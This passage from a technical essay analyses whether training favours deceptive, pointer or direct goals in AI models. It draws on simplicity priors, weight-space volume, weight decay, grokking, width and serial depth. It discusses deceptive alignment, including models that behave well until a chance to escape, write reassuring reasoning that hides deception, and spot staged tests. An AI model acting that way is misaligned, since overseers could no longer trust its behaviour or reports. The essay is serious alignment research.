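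The learner sees a series of inputs and has to predict a yes-or-no label for each. Every program is $T$ bits long, starts with the same probability and outputs a probability for "yes". Error is measured in bits: a learner that gave the true label a probability of 1/2 has an error of one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 has an error of two. Now take any program $q$ that predicts well within the limits. Because of padding, programs that behave like $q$ make up at least $2^{-K(q)}$ of the total. The learner's probability for the whole series of labels is an average over all the programs, so it is at least that share multiplied by $q$'s own probability for the series:

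$$P_{\text{learner}} \ge 2^{-K(q)}\, P_q$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total errors:

$$E_{\text{learner}} \le K(q) + E_q$$

If $q$ takes 300 bits to describe, the learner's total error is at most 300 bits more than $q$'s, however many labels there are.

For networks, Bushnaq replaces the programs with weight settings drawn evenly from a large box and uses the same reasoning. Take a setting $w^*$ that predicts well. Let $V_\epsilon$ be the share of the box whose settings give nearly the same predictions as $w^*$, with the logarithm of each probability differing by at most $\epsilon$. After $N$ labels,

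$$E_{\text{learner}} \le -\log_2 V_\epsilon + N\epsilon + E_{w^*}$$

The volume term $-\log_2 V_\epsilon$ replaces the description length $K(q)$. If settings like $w^*$ fill $2^{-110}$ of the box, that term is 110 bits. The extra term $N\epsilon$ accounts for the small differences in predictions.

The volume behind the learning coefficient covers weight settings whose average error on the training distribution is small, so it can include both a deceptive model and a model with the direct goal. Bushnaq's volume covers only settings that match $w^*$ on every input the learner might meet, which separates the two models if some possible input makes them behave differently enough. This requirement also makes the volume harder to measure, and Bushnaq leaves open whether the sampling methods used for learning coefficients could estimate it.

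Neither bound requires new inputs to resemble old ones, so both still hold after a model leaves training. But they limit only the total error, not when it occurs. A learner could predict almost perfectly throughout training and then make a 100-bit error on one input, by giving the right action a probability of $2^{-100}$. The bounds therefore offer little reassurance if that input is the model's first real opportunity to escape.

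Bushnaq's derivation sets a hard limit on run time, and the machine cuts off any program that exceeds it. Among programs that finish in time, only description length affects the prior, so a faster program gets no extra weight. The choice of programming language can still matter near the limit, because translating a program from one language to another may make it slower. Bushnaq's result therefore connects simplicity with volume, but it does not support the speed argument as a preference among goals whose programs all finish in time.

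### Two conjectures

Bushnaq states two conjectures that would come close to showing that programs and networks favour the same things, which the similar form of the two bounds does not show on its own. Conjecture 1 is that a learner that uses programs does as well as any good setting of a network's weights, with an added error of at most the setting's volume term plus the bits needed to describe the network's architecture. Conjecture 2 is that a learner that uses networks does as well as any good program, with an added error of at most the program's description length plus the bits needed to build a programmable computer inside the network. Both allow for small rounding errors. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like switching programming languages.

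Conjecture 1 roughly corresponds to the simplicity-bias bound, because it implies that whatever has a large volume in a network also has a fairly short program. Conjecture 2 would add the missing minimum on volume, because it implies that anything with a short program also has a fairly large volume. Someone who argues that the deceptive goal has a large volume because it is simple needs this second implication.

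Bushnaq expects something like Conjecture 1 to be true, since a program with enough time can simulate any network. He thinks Conjecture 2 is generally false, because his definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. Conjecture 2 might hold for networks that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out their reasoning. He originally thought this ability would be enough, but the proof was harder than expected. Unused weights must not affect the computation, whatever their values, and his constructions kept using more than one bit of volume for each bit of program.

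Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives another reason for caution. He studied transformers that run the same layers in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision. For complicated functions, the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function is proportional to $K/\log_2 K$, where $K$ is the function's description length. This result concerns the network with the smallest weights for each function, whereas volume depends on all the networks that compute it. Musat also considered drawing the weights independently as the network grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small weights vanishes. If that number stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. He leaves open whether the first case could still favour short programs, so the result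 counts against an easy proof of Conjecture 2 but does not refute it.

*Solomonoff induction* casts doubt on whether it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat a particular network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior. The universal prior depends on a description length that nobody can compute, while any learner that people can build has a computable measure of simplicity. Even if a network favours functions that compress well, its measure of simplicity might rank goals differently than the length of their shortest programs does.

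### Local search is not conditioning

Critics of the analogy also object that all these results leave out how SGD reaches a solution. Bayesian conditioning applies to every setting of the weights at once, while SGD changes a single setting slightly at each step. Because of this path dependence, SGD may fail to reach a solution that has a short program and a large volume. Evolution, which also works by small changes, has had great difficulty producing wheels, even though they are simple.

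One example from machine learning is parity, the task of saying whether an odd number of the inputs in a hidden subset are 1. A short program can do this, and linear algebra can find the subset given enough examples. But networks trained by gradient descent have trouble learning parity when the subset is large. Getting part of the subset right does not improve the predictions, so the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs belong to it.

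Valle Pérez and colleagues tested how much this matters on their small network. They trained it on 118 of the 128 possible inputs and compared how often training found each function with how often random sampling would find it, which they approximated with a Gaussian process. The two frequencies agreed closely, though with some scatter. Ordinary SGD never fitted this data perfectly, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples a network gets wrong. The agreement was also much worse when they assumed a narrower distribution of weights for the sampling, so it depended partly on a choice that SGD does not determine.

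In the larger experiment by Mingard and colleagues, SGD could reach nearly all of the volume, so the critics' objection does not apply everywhere. But in digit recognition, small improvements help from the start. Carlsmith pointed out that a deceptive goal loses reward until the model understands its situation, so learning one could be more like learning parity.

### Three goals with three different winners

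Without Conjecture 2, the simplicity, speed and volume arguments can each favour a different goal. The following table gives an example with invented numbers. It assumes that the task itself takes 100 steps and lists the extra steps each goal requires.

| Goal | Description length | Extra steps | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 400 bits | 0 | $2^{-420}$ |
| Pointer | 120 bits | 5 | $2^{-110}$ |
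| Deceptive | 40 bits | 20 | $2^{-130}$ |

The simplicity argument predicts the deceptive goal, which takes the fewest bits to describe. The speed argument predicts the direct goal, which needs no extra steps, and the volume argument predicts the pointer goal, which has about a million times the volume of the deceptive one.

If padding alone determined the volumes, each would be exactly $2^{-K}$, and the deceptive goal would also win on volume, with $2^{-40}$. In the example, it has much less volume because the network is assumed to need many specific weights to reason from a long-term goal to good behaviour, even though a program could reuse its planning routine. The pointer goal has slightly more volume than $2^{-K}$ would give, perhaps because many different references lead to the same objective. All three volumes obey the simplicity-bias bound if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 10. The pointer goal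 is exactly at its maximum, while the deceptive goal is 100 bits below its maximum of $2^{-30}$.

When simplicity and speed are combined, the favored goal depends on how heavily each step is penalized. With a linear penalty of $g$ bits per step, the totals are 400 bits for the direct goal, $120 + 5g$ for the pointer goal and $40 + 20g$ for the deceptive goal. The deceptive goal has the lowest total until $15g = 80$, or about 5.3 bits per step. The pointer goal then has the lowest total until $5g = 280$, or 56 bits per step, and above that the direct goal does.

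| Price of run time | Direct | Pointer | Deceptive | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per step | 400 | 125 | 60 | Deceptive |
| 10 bits per step | 400 | 170 | 240 | Pointer |
| 60 bits per step | 400 | 420 | 1,240 | Direct |
| Logarithm of total steps | 406.6 | 126.7 | 46.9 | Deceptive |

These penalties are large, since at 5.3 bits per step each extra step makes a goal about 40 times less probable. Under Levin's logarithmic penalty, the deceptive goal ranks well ahead of the pointer goal, because its description is 80 bits shorter and taking 120 steps instead of 105 adds only 0.19 bits. The two would tie only if the deceptive goal took about $2^{80}$ times as many steps as the pointer goal.

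The pointer goal's lead on volume is no more secure. The table gives the volume of only one deceptive goal, and a little over a million other deceptive goals of the same size would together have more volume than the pointer goal. The result could also reverse if SGD ended up in the deceptive region more than a million times as often as its volume suggests.

A hard limit on run time, as in Bushnaq's derivation, has a different effect from any penalty on run time. If the limit is 120 steps or more, all three goals fit within it, and the deceptive goal has the shortest description. If the limit is between 105 and 119 steps, the deceptive goal no longer fits, and the pointer goal has the shorter description of the two that remain. If it is between 100 and 104, only the direct goal fits. A simplicity prior with a limit of 110 steps therefore predicts the pointer goal, and so does the volume argument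 with the numbers in the table. Finding a pointer goal in an experiment would not be enough to show which of the two explanations was right.

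## Changing weight decay and the number of parameters

Developers choose the strength of weight decay and the number of parameters before training, so both are easy to vary in an experiment. The simplicity, speed and volume arguments make different predictions about the effects of changing each, though some predictions depend on quantities that someone would have to measure first.

### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

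The simplest form of weight decay adds an L2 penalty to the training loss, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training then minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. The square root of the sum, $\lVert w\rVert$, is the norm of the weights.

Bayes' rule leads to the same expression. Suppose the prior over weights is Gaussian, so that each weight independently follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $L$ is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, as it is for the usual classification loss, the posterior density is proportional to

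$$e^{-L(w)}\; e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The negative logarithm of this is the penalised loss, with $\alpha = 1/\sigma^2$. Stronger decay therefore corresponds to a narrower prior, and quadrupling $\alpha$ halves $\sigma$. In practice, $L$ is usually an average over $N$ examples rather than a sum. Then $\sigma^2 = 1/(N\alpha)$, so the same $\alpha$ implies a narrower prior with more data.

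The strong form of the volume hypothesis uses the same posterior, with the Gaussian as its prior $\rho$, so changing the decay changes the measure of volume. Take two small regions of equal size and equal loss, with a sum of squared parameters of about 100 in region $A$ and 400 in region $B$. If $\sigma^2$ is 100, $A$ has $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times the volume of $B$ under this prior. Doubling the decay squares this ratio, to about 20, and multiplying the decay by ten raises the ratio to about 3.3 million.

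However, penalised training searches for the point with the highest posterior density, while the volume argument adds up the density over a whole region. That point can be far from where most of the probability lies. For example, a Gaussian over a million weights has its highest density at zero, but almost every random draw from it has a norm close to $1{,}000\,\sigma$. The penalty is a good guide to volume only if the noise in SGD makes training sample roughly in proportion to the posterior.

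### What the three arguments predict about decay

According to the volume argument, stronger decay should favour goals that a network can pursue with small weights. A network with the direct goal needs weights to store the training objective, and a network with a deceptive goal needs weights to reason from that goal to good behaviour. Nobody knows which of the two needs the larger weight norm, so the argument predicts that the mix of goals will shift, but not in which direction.

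The simplicity argument predicts a shift only if the norm rises and falls with description length. Musat's result on looped transformers suggests that it does in some networks, since the smallest norm with which they can compute a function grows almost in proportion to the function's description length. In other networks, the norm can fall without the description getting shorter. Suppose a network uses a feature through one weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. If the same feature is available in 100 places, the network can produce the same output with 100 weights of 0.01, which add only 0.01 to the sum. An L2 penalty favours the second arrangement, although its description is no shorter.

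Weight decay should have no direct effect under the speed argument, because a standard network performs the same multiplications in the same number of layers whether a weight is 2 or 0.002. Decay might weaken the weights that carry out deceptive reasoning, but that would be an effect on the weights rather than on computation time, and the volume argument would predict it too.

### Two confounds

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer doubles its inputs but leaves its outputs unchanged. Scaling down these weights therefore does not change the network's output, so a penalty on their size cannot favour one function over another.

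Weight scale can be irrelevant even without normalisation. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a perceptron (a single-layer network) with no threshold term. With seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, it answers "no" to everything only if all seven weights are negative, which has a probability of 1/128 however wide the Gaussian the weights are drawn from. With a threshold term, the probability of always answering "no" approaches 1/2 as the threshold's distribution gets wider relative to that of the weights. Developers often apply decay to the weights but not to the thresholds, so stronger decay could make constant answers more common just by making the thresholds relatively larger.

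Decay can also affect a network with normalisation layers by changing how fast it learns. If multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, it divides the gradient by $c$, so the size of a plain SGD step relative to the weights changes by a factor of $1/c^2$. Halving the weights makes each step four times as large relative to them, much as a higher learning rate would. An experimenter who found that decay changed a network's goal would have to check whether a higher learning rate did the same.

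The other confound comes from AdamW, a widely used variant of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, $\sqrt{v_i}$, and would divide the gradient of an L2 penalty along with the rest. AdamW applies the decay separately. Leaving out some smoothing, its update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\left(\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}} + \beta\, w_i\right)$$

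where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the decay. The weight stops moving when $g_i = -\beta\sqrt{v_i}\,w_i$, whereas with an L2 penalty it stops when $g_i = -\alpha w_i$. AdamW therefore acts like an L2 penalty of strength $\beta\sqrt{v_i}$, which differs from weight to weight and changes as training goes on. No fixed Gaussian prior matches this exactly, so experiments that use AdamW test the prior only approximately.

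### How a deceptive goal might drift

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger remarks that once a deceptive model has a long-term goal, gradient descent no longer changes that goal, "except for regularization updates". Regularisation here means pressures such as weight decay that act on the weights without regard to reward. A deceptive model that wants stamps behaves just like one that wants paperclips, so the loss has no gradient in the weights that determine which of the two it wants. All that remains for those weights is the decay:

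$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\alpha)\,w$$

If $\eta\alpha$ is 0.0001, a weight halves in about 6,900 steps and falls below a ten-thousandth of its original size within 100,000.

The whole goal could not disappear this way. If it became too weak to give the model a reason to behave well, the model would lose reward, and training would push the weights back up. Decay should instead move the model towards whichever long-term goal needs the smallest weights and still motivates good behaviour. Hubinger's remark thus implies that a deceptive goal could drift for as long as training continues without changing the model's behaviour in training.

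*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, proves that a drift of this kind occurs in gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under weak L2 decay. The weights first move almost as if there were no decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order $1/\alpha$, they begin to move slowly along that set, reducing their norm. This drift can carry a model from one goal to another only if a continuous path of equally good weights connects the two. That is a strong assumption, because a network halfway between pursuing paperclips and pursuing stamps might pursue neither strongly enough to perform well.

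A direct goal should drift much less. Almost any change to it would alter the model's behavior in training, so further training would reverse it. Researchers could test this by building models with known goals of each kind and continuing to train them under several strengths of decay. Their reward would stay constant, and tests outside training would show whether their goals had changed. If the theorem carries over, deceptive goals should drift faster under stronger decay and direct goals should stay the same.

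The drift could end at a pointer goal instead of another deceptive goal, since a pointer goal also earns full reward. Weight decay would move the model there if the pointer goal needs smaller weights and a path leads to it. Drift also weakens the motive for deception, because a model can't protect its goal by behaving well if training changes the goal regardless of behaviour. Carlsmith made the same argument about simplification.

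### An experiment that changes the prior

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* describes an experiment that changed the prior over weights directly and checked whether the results of training changed accordingly. The experiment used networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off for large positive or negative inputs. With small random weights, these networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, which physicists call the ordered regime. With large random weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs lead to unrelated outputs, which is the chaotic regime.

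The networks had ten layers of 40 units, seven inputs that were each 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8 and drew 100 million random networks to measure how often each function appeared. At a standard deviation of 1, the volume of a function fell with its complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so a random network was roughly equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. At 8, the simplest functions still had about $10^{25}$ times the average volume, but there are so many complicated functions that a random network nearly always computed one.

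The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, using 1,000 random starts for each setting, until the networks made no errors on those inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set. When the correct function was simple, the networks that started with small weights did much better on the other 64 inputs than those that started with large weights. When it was very complicated, both kinds did badly. The networks with small starting weights typically learned a function simpler than the correct one, and those with large starting weights learned a more complicated one.

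A calculation from Bayes' rule predicted the main features of what SGD found from either starting distribution. For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied the measured prior by the average chance that the best functions at that level would fit a random training set. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 images of digits or 5,000 colour photographs also did worse on new images when their starting weights were larger.

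The experiment helps to separate the effect of volume from that of simplicity. Widening the distribution of starting weights changes a function's volume, but not how much a compression method can shorten its list of outputs. A simplicity argument that uses a fixed language therefore predicts no change in what the networks learn. In the experiment, what they learned changed greatly, in the direction predicted from the volumes.

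The experiment is less informative about weight decay, because the researchers varied the starting weights and not the decay. They report that they could weaken the bias towards simple functions but not significantly strengthen it, so the experiment gives no reason to think stronger decay would make networks favour simpler functions than they already do. The bias of ReLU networks hardly changed with the starting weights. This is probably because multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without thresholds by a positive number also multiplies its output by a positive number, which cannot turn a "yes" into a "no".

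### Grokking and circuit efficiency

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Grokking is the best-studied case where weight decay seems to change how a network generalises while its training accuracy stays perfect.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a competition between two circuits, mechanisms inside a network that each produce answers. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes the answer by a general method. The usual loss is lower when the network is more confident in the right answer, so training pushes both circuits to give that answer a higher score, or logit. Higher logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. The memorising circuit is faster to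 learn, but if the general one is more efficient, training can keep lowering the total loss by shifting weight norm from the memorising circuit to the general one.

The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit should stay equally efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a sum of squared weights of 20 to reach a given logit, and the memorising circuit needs $D/100$ when there are $D$ examples. The two are equally efficient at 2,000 examples. Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same number, so it does not change this critical size.

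Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 when they reach 113. Networks that could only memorise did need a larger norm to reach the same logits when there were more examples, and networks that used the general method did not. The researchers also took networks that had generalised perfectly and trained them further on a small part of the same data. When that part had fewer than a certain number of examples, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new sums fell almost to zero. The curves of accuracy against number of examples were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicted.

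They also looked for networks in which the two circuits ended up about equally strong. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six settled at middling accuracy on new sums, including one at 83%.

If goals behave like these circuits, the strength of weight decay could affect how long a network takes to change goals without affecting which goal it ends up with. Finding the same goals under weak and strong decay would not show that decay is irrelevant, because both settings favour the more efficient goal. Training without any decay would be a better comparison, but still an imperfect one. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also happens without decay, though more slowly, and suspect that gradient descent has some other bias towards efficient circuits.

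### What later work on grokking changed

Later studies confirmed that decay affects the timing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, September 2026) covers 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers that learned modular arithmetic. The time until the network generalised was roughly proportional to the strength of the decay raised to the power of −0.64, so doubling the decay shortened that time by about 36%. The theorem on slow drift suggests a reduction closer to 50%. The fitted formula, which also included width, the amount of data and the learning rate, accounted for 73% of the variation.

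Two papers offer competing explanations. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) attributes the return to memorising, and the intermediate cases, to how the amount of data changes the shape of the loss. With few examples the loss has optima that memorise, with many it has optima that generalise, and in between it can have both. Two of the predictions that Varma and colleagues confirmed therefore also fit a theory that does not depend on comparing the efficiency of circuits. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar delay in a linear network that could not memorise its data, and attributes it to the time random noise takes to push the network out of a poorer solution. The paper suggests that "grokking" may refer to several different phenomena.

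*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant later study for the volume argument. The researchers used one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67 and estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method keeps a running estimate of these volumes and steers away from combinations it has already visited, so it can reach rare ones. Among networks with the same low training loss, those that generalised took up far more volume than those that memorised. They also found no low-volume bottleneck between the two groups. They compare memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, and grokking to the glass slowly settling into a more stable arrangement.

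Zhang and colleagues also held the norm fixed at 30, which is known to prevent grokking. Typical networks still generalised better than trained ones, although by much less than before, so the low norm of generalising networks cannot be the only reason for their larger volume. An optimiser based on the sampling method also found networks that generalised with a high norm, without the delay and without weight decay. This counts against theories in which generalising requires a low norm. It is consistent with the theory of Varma and colleagues, because a circuit can be efficient and still have a large norm if its logits are large enough.

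Volume predicts where these networks end up much better than it predicts when they get there. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that networks trained with AdamW stay in a region of small volume for a long time even though a much larger one is within reach, and that the volume estimates do not describe how networks move between regions. Even after a network has grokked, it may not be typical of the region it has reached. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares AdamW-trained networks with networks sampled from where volume is largest. Both kinds solved the original arithmetic task. After both had memorised additional noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test problems right, and the trained ones about 75%.

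So a trained network can differ from a typical one with the same test accuracy. If this is also true of goals, the volume argument could be right about the size of each region but still mispredict which model a developer gets, particularly if training stops early. The evidence supports the drift prediction somewhat better. Grokking shows that a network's behaviour on new inputs can change completely while its answers in training stay correct. But its training loss is still falling slightly during the change, whereas two deceptive goals that lead to identical behaviour would give the same loss.

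### What the three arguments predict about size

A developer can add parameters by making each layer wider. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them and the number of multiplications, but adds no serial steps. If the speed argument concerns serial steps, width should have no direct effect. If it concerns total operations, every goal requires the same extra computation, because the network performs all its multiplications whatever its goal. Width could still help a deceptive model indirectly, by giving it room to work out its strategy in parallel with the task. It would not help if the model had to decide how to behave before it could begin the task, as Carlsmith assumed in his estimate.

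The simplicity argument leads to three different predictions about adding parameters. In his talk, Hubinger said that bigger models can find algorithms that are simpler but use more computation. The deceptive goal, as he describes it, is such an algorithm, which suggests that deception becomes more common with size. On the "contributors to reward" reading, any preference for simple goals should fade as parameters become plentiful, but on the "extra criteria" reading it should persist. An experiment that varies width could therefore help to choose between versions of the argument, but hardly any result would contradict all of them.

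Applying the volume argument requires measuring how the volume of each goal changes with width. Existing theory suggests that very wide networks differ little from one another. Developers usually draw smaller starting weights for wider layers, so that the values passing through the network stay about the same size. Under this rule, the probability of each function changes less and less as the layers widen, because the random network approaches a Gaussian process. The tanh experiment also compared its small trained networks with calculations for infinitely wide ones, and the results were close.

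The padding argument of Buzaglo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, with 1,000 hidden units, the minimum volume was $2^{-6{,}000}$ for a function that five units can compute and $2^{-24{,}000}$ for one that needs 50. With 10,000 hidden units, these minimums fall to $2^{-42{,}000}$ and $2^{-60{,}000}$, but the first is still $2^{18{,}000}$ times the second. The ratio of the true volumes could change, since these are only minimums.

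### Three measurements of width

Three groups have measured how width affects randomly sampled networks compared with networks trained by gradient descent, and their results seem to conflict. In a 2024 study with two classes and at most 32 examples, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the study, making networks wider improved the ones trained by SGD but not the randomly drawn ones.

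*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated volumes with the same kind of sampling later used on grokking. It found that typical networks with a low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD, and that this advantage was greater in narrow networks. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

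Pakman and colleagues, who estimated volumes for image classifiers, report that wider networks generalised better under random sampling too. Their standard network had about 76,000 weights and a hidden layer of 64 units, and the wider one had about 152,000 weights and a hidden layer of 128 units. The table gives the percentage of new images that each network classified correctly.

| Images and number of training examples | Random sampling, 64 units | Random sampling, 128 units | SGD, 64 units | SGD, 128 units |
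|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 | 58.0 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 87.3 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 75.7 | 79.8 |

The extra width improved random sampling by about two percentage points on digits and by less on clothing, where one of the three comparisons showed no gain. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets used.

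The studies' results are more consistent on the difference between SGD and random sampling than on random sampling alone. Greater width helped SGD more than it helped random sampling in five of the six comparisons in the table. Peleg and Hein found that it helped only SGD, and Yang and colleagues found that typical networks lost their advantage over SGD as width increased. All three results suggest that SGD's effect beyond that of volume becomes more important in wider networks. In the equation that Scherlis and Belrose use to separate volume from training, this would be a larger density term, so volume would predict the results of training less well.

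The pattern is far from certain. SGD's results for the narrower network varied by several percentage points between runs. When Pakman and colleagues used the whole training set at every step instead of small batches, widening the network slightly reduced the gap between gradient descent and random sampling on digits but increased it on clothing. Both networks are also tiny by current standards.

These networks also show that volume can matter when norm does not. Every weight is either 1 or −1, so all weight settings of a given network have the same norm, and weight decay would not favour any of them over the others. Settings that generalise moderately well still greatly outnumber those that generalise very badly or very well.

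### Why size is hard to test on goals

None of these experiments compared two goals. The obvious way to do so, comparing how often large and small language models behave deceptively, would be misleading because the larger model would probably also know more about how people train models and be better at planning. A model cannot use the deceptive strategy until it understands its situation, so deception could become more common with size even if the inductive bias stayed the same. More deception in the larger model would not by itself show that having more room for computation favors simple goals.

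Hubinger expects that once models get better at recognising staged opportunities to misbehave, these tests will stop exposing the deceptive ones. The measured rate of deception might therefore rise with model size and then fall, while the proportion of models with a deceptive goal kept rising.

One way to reduce this problem is to use a stand-in task simple enough for even the smallest network to learn either solution. The experimenter would train networks of different widths to the same loss and count how often each solution appears over many random starts. Stopping every network after the same number of steps would not be enough, because wide networks might show the general solution more often just by reaching it sooner. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the width made networks generalise about 1.2 times as fast.

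## Limiting depth and run time

A developer can limit how many steps a model performs in sequence by using fewer layers or allowing less written reasoning. Under the speed argument, the deceptive goal needs the most extra steps, so it should be the first to become rarer as the limit tightens. Carlsmith compares deception to being a murderer under questioning. Having less time to think hurts the murderer more than an innocent suspect, because the murderer has to invent an account of the evening and keep its details consistent, while the innocent suspect only has to remember.

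A limit does not change what a simplicity prior predicts until it excludes the program with the shortest description. In the invented example with three goals, the prediction switches from the deceptive goal to the pointer goal only when the limit falls below 120 steps.

Both arguments therefore predict fewer deceptive models under a tight enough limit, and only how the number falls could distinguish them. A penalty on every step should make deceptive models gradually rarer as the penalty grows, whereas a limit should make them disappear abruptly. Tasks of different lengths can hide this difference. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly from 60 to 100 steps, and deception adds 20. With a limit of 120 steps, a deceptive model can do every task. With a limit of 110, it fails the quarter of tasks that need more than 90 steps, and with a limit of 100, it fails half of them. Its reward falls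 gradually as the limit tightens, even though each task has a sharp threshold, so the experiment needs tasks that all take the same number of steps.

Under the volume argument, changing a network's depth changes the parameter-function map, and so the volume of every goal. Whether a goal's volume grows or shrinks can depend on the starting weights. If these are large enough to put a tanh network in the chaotic regime, extra layers should give complicated functions more volume, because each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. Someone would have to measure whether removing layers increases or reduces the volume of a deceptive goal.

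### Depth as a ceiling

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes speed in machine learning as traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". A standard network runs all its layers on every input, so shortening a computation that already fits in those layers saves no time. But a network with 100 layers can't run a computation that needs 101 layers in sequence.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated this ceiling for Google's Gemma 3 language models. They broke each network's calculation into operations on at most two numbers, then counted the serial steps in the longest chain. This gave an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the bound is only about 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters. The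 true depths may be lower, since a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might need fewer serial steps.

Planning may need many steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of very low depth cannot solve some planning problems that longer computations solve efficiently. They expect a network of limited depth to have difficulty doing much planning in a single pass.

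Some chains of reasoning need fewer layers than they have steps, though. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports an experiment in which transformers learned to follow a chain of look-ups through a sequence, and each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could learn. A network can do this by joining neighbouring links in parallel, so that one-step links become two-step links and then four-step links. If the steps of deceptive reasoning can be combined in the same way, ten steps would take about four layers.

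Carlsmith estimates that deciding to behave well takes ten steps in 10,000, or 0.1% of a network's computation, but this figure depends on what counts as a step. If each step of reasoning needs a whole layer, ten steps take up 10% of a 100-layer network, or about 4% if the steps combine. Even these larger shares would prevent deception only on tasks that need nearly all the layers.

### How written reasoning loosens the ceiling

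Each token a model writes takes another pass through the network, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform a computation 100,000 layers long, provided it can put the intermediate results into words. Developers can read those words, but Hubinger doubts this helps much, because a deceptive model can write whatever will reassure them and still reason deceptively within each pass. The reasoning it hides within a single pass is still limited by the network's depth, however much the model writes.

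In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the depth available between one written token and the next has grown slowly in recent years. By their count, which differs slightly from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in writing exceeds 17,000 steps. Developers have mostly added written reasoning instead of depth. Some newer designs could allow considerably more depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing anything, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal values back into itself without turning them into text. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use loops, though the company's chief scientist puts its depth at less than twice that of GPT-4.

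These counts leave out steps that pass through readable text, so they can change greatly with the definition of "readable". DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text at once and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's longest chain of unreadable steps is 28.6 times as long as the matching Gemma model's if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they count as readable. The speed argument concerns every step, readable or not, so neither ratio measures how much run time a deceptive goal adds.

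### Removing layers, capping reasoning and penalising length

An experimenter can limit run time by removing layers, capping the number of tokens a model may write before it answers, or subtracting reward for each token. These interventions can have different effects, though people often discuss them as one.

Removing layers lowers the limit on computation in each pass, but it also removes parameters and can change how easily a network trains. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks of depth 2 generalised in four of five runs, after an average delay of 72,000 training steps, while networks of depth 4 did not generalise in any run. Networks of depth 8 generalised in three of five runs, after about 33,000 steps, but they had normalisation and shortcut connections that let values skip layers. A network of depth 4 should be able to compute anything that a network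 of depth 2 and the same width can, so the problem was in training. If a solution disappears at some depth, an experimenter could easily mistake a training problem like this for an effect of the limit on computation. Looped transformers avoid part of the difficulty, because running the same layers four times instead of twice doubles the depth without adding weights.

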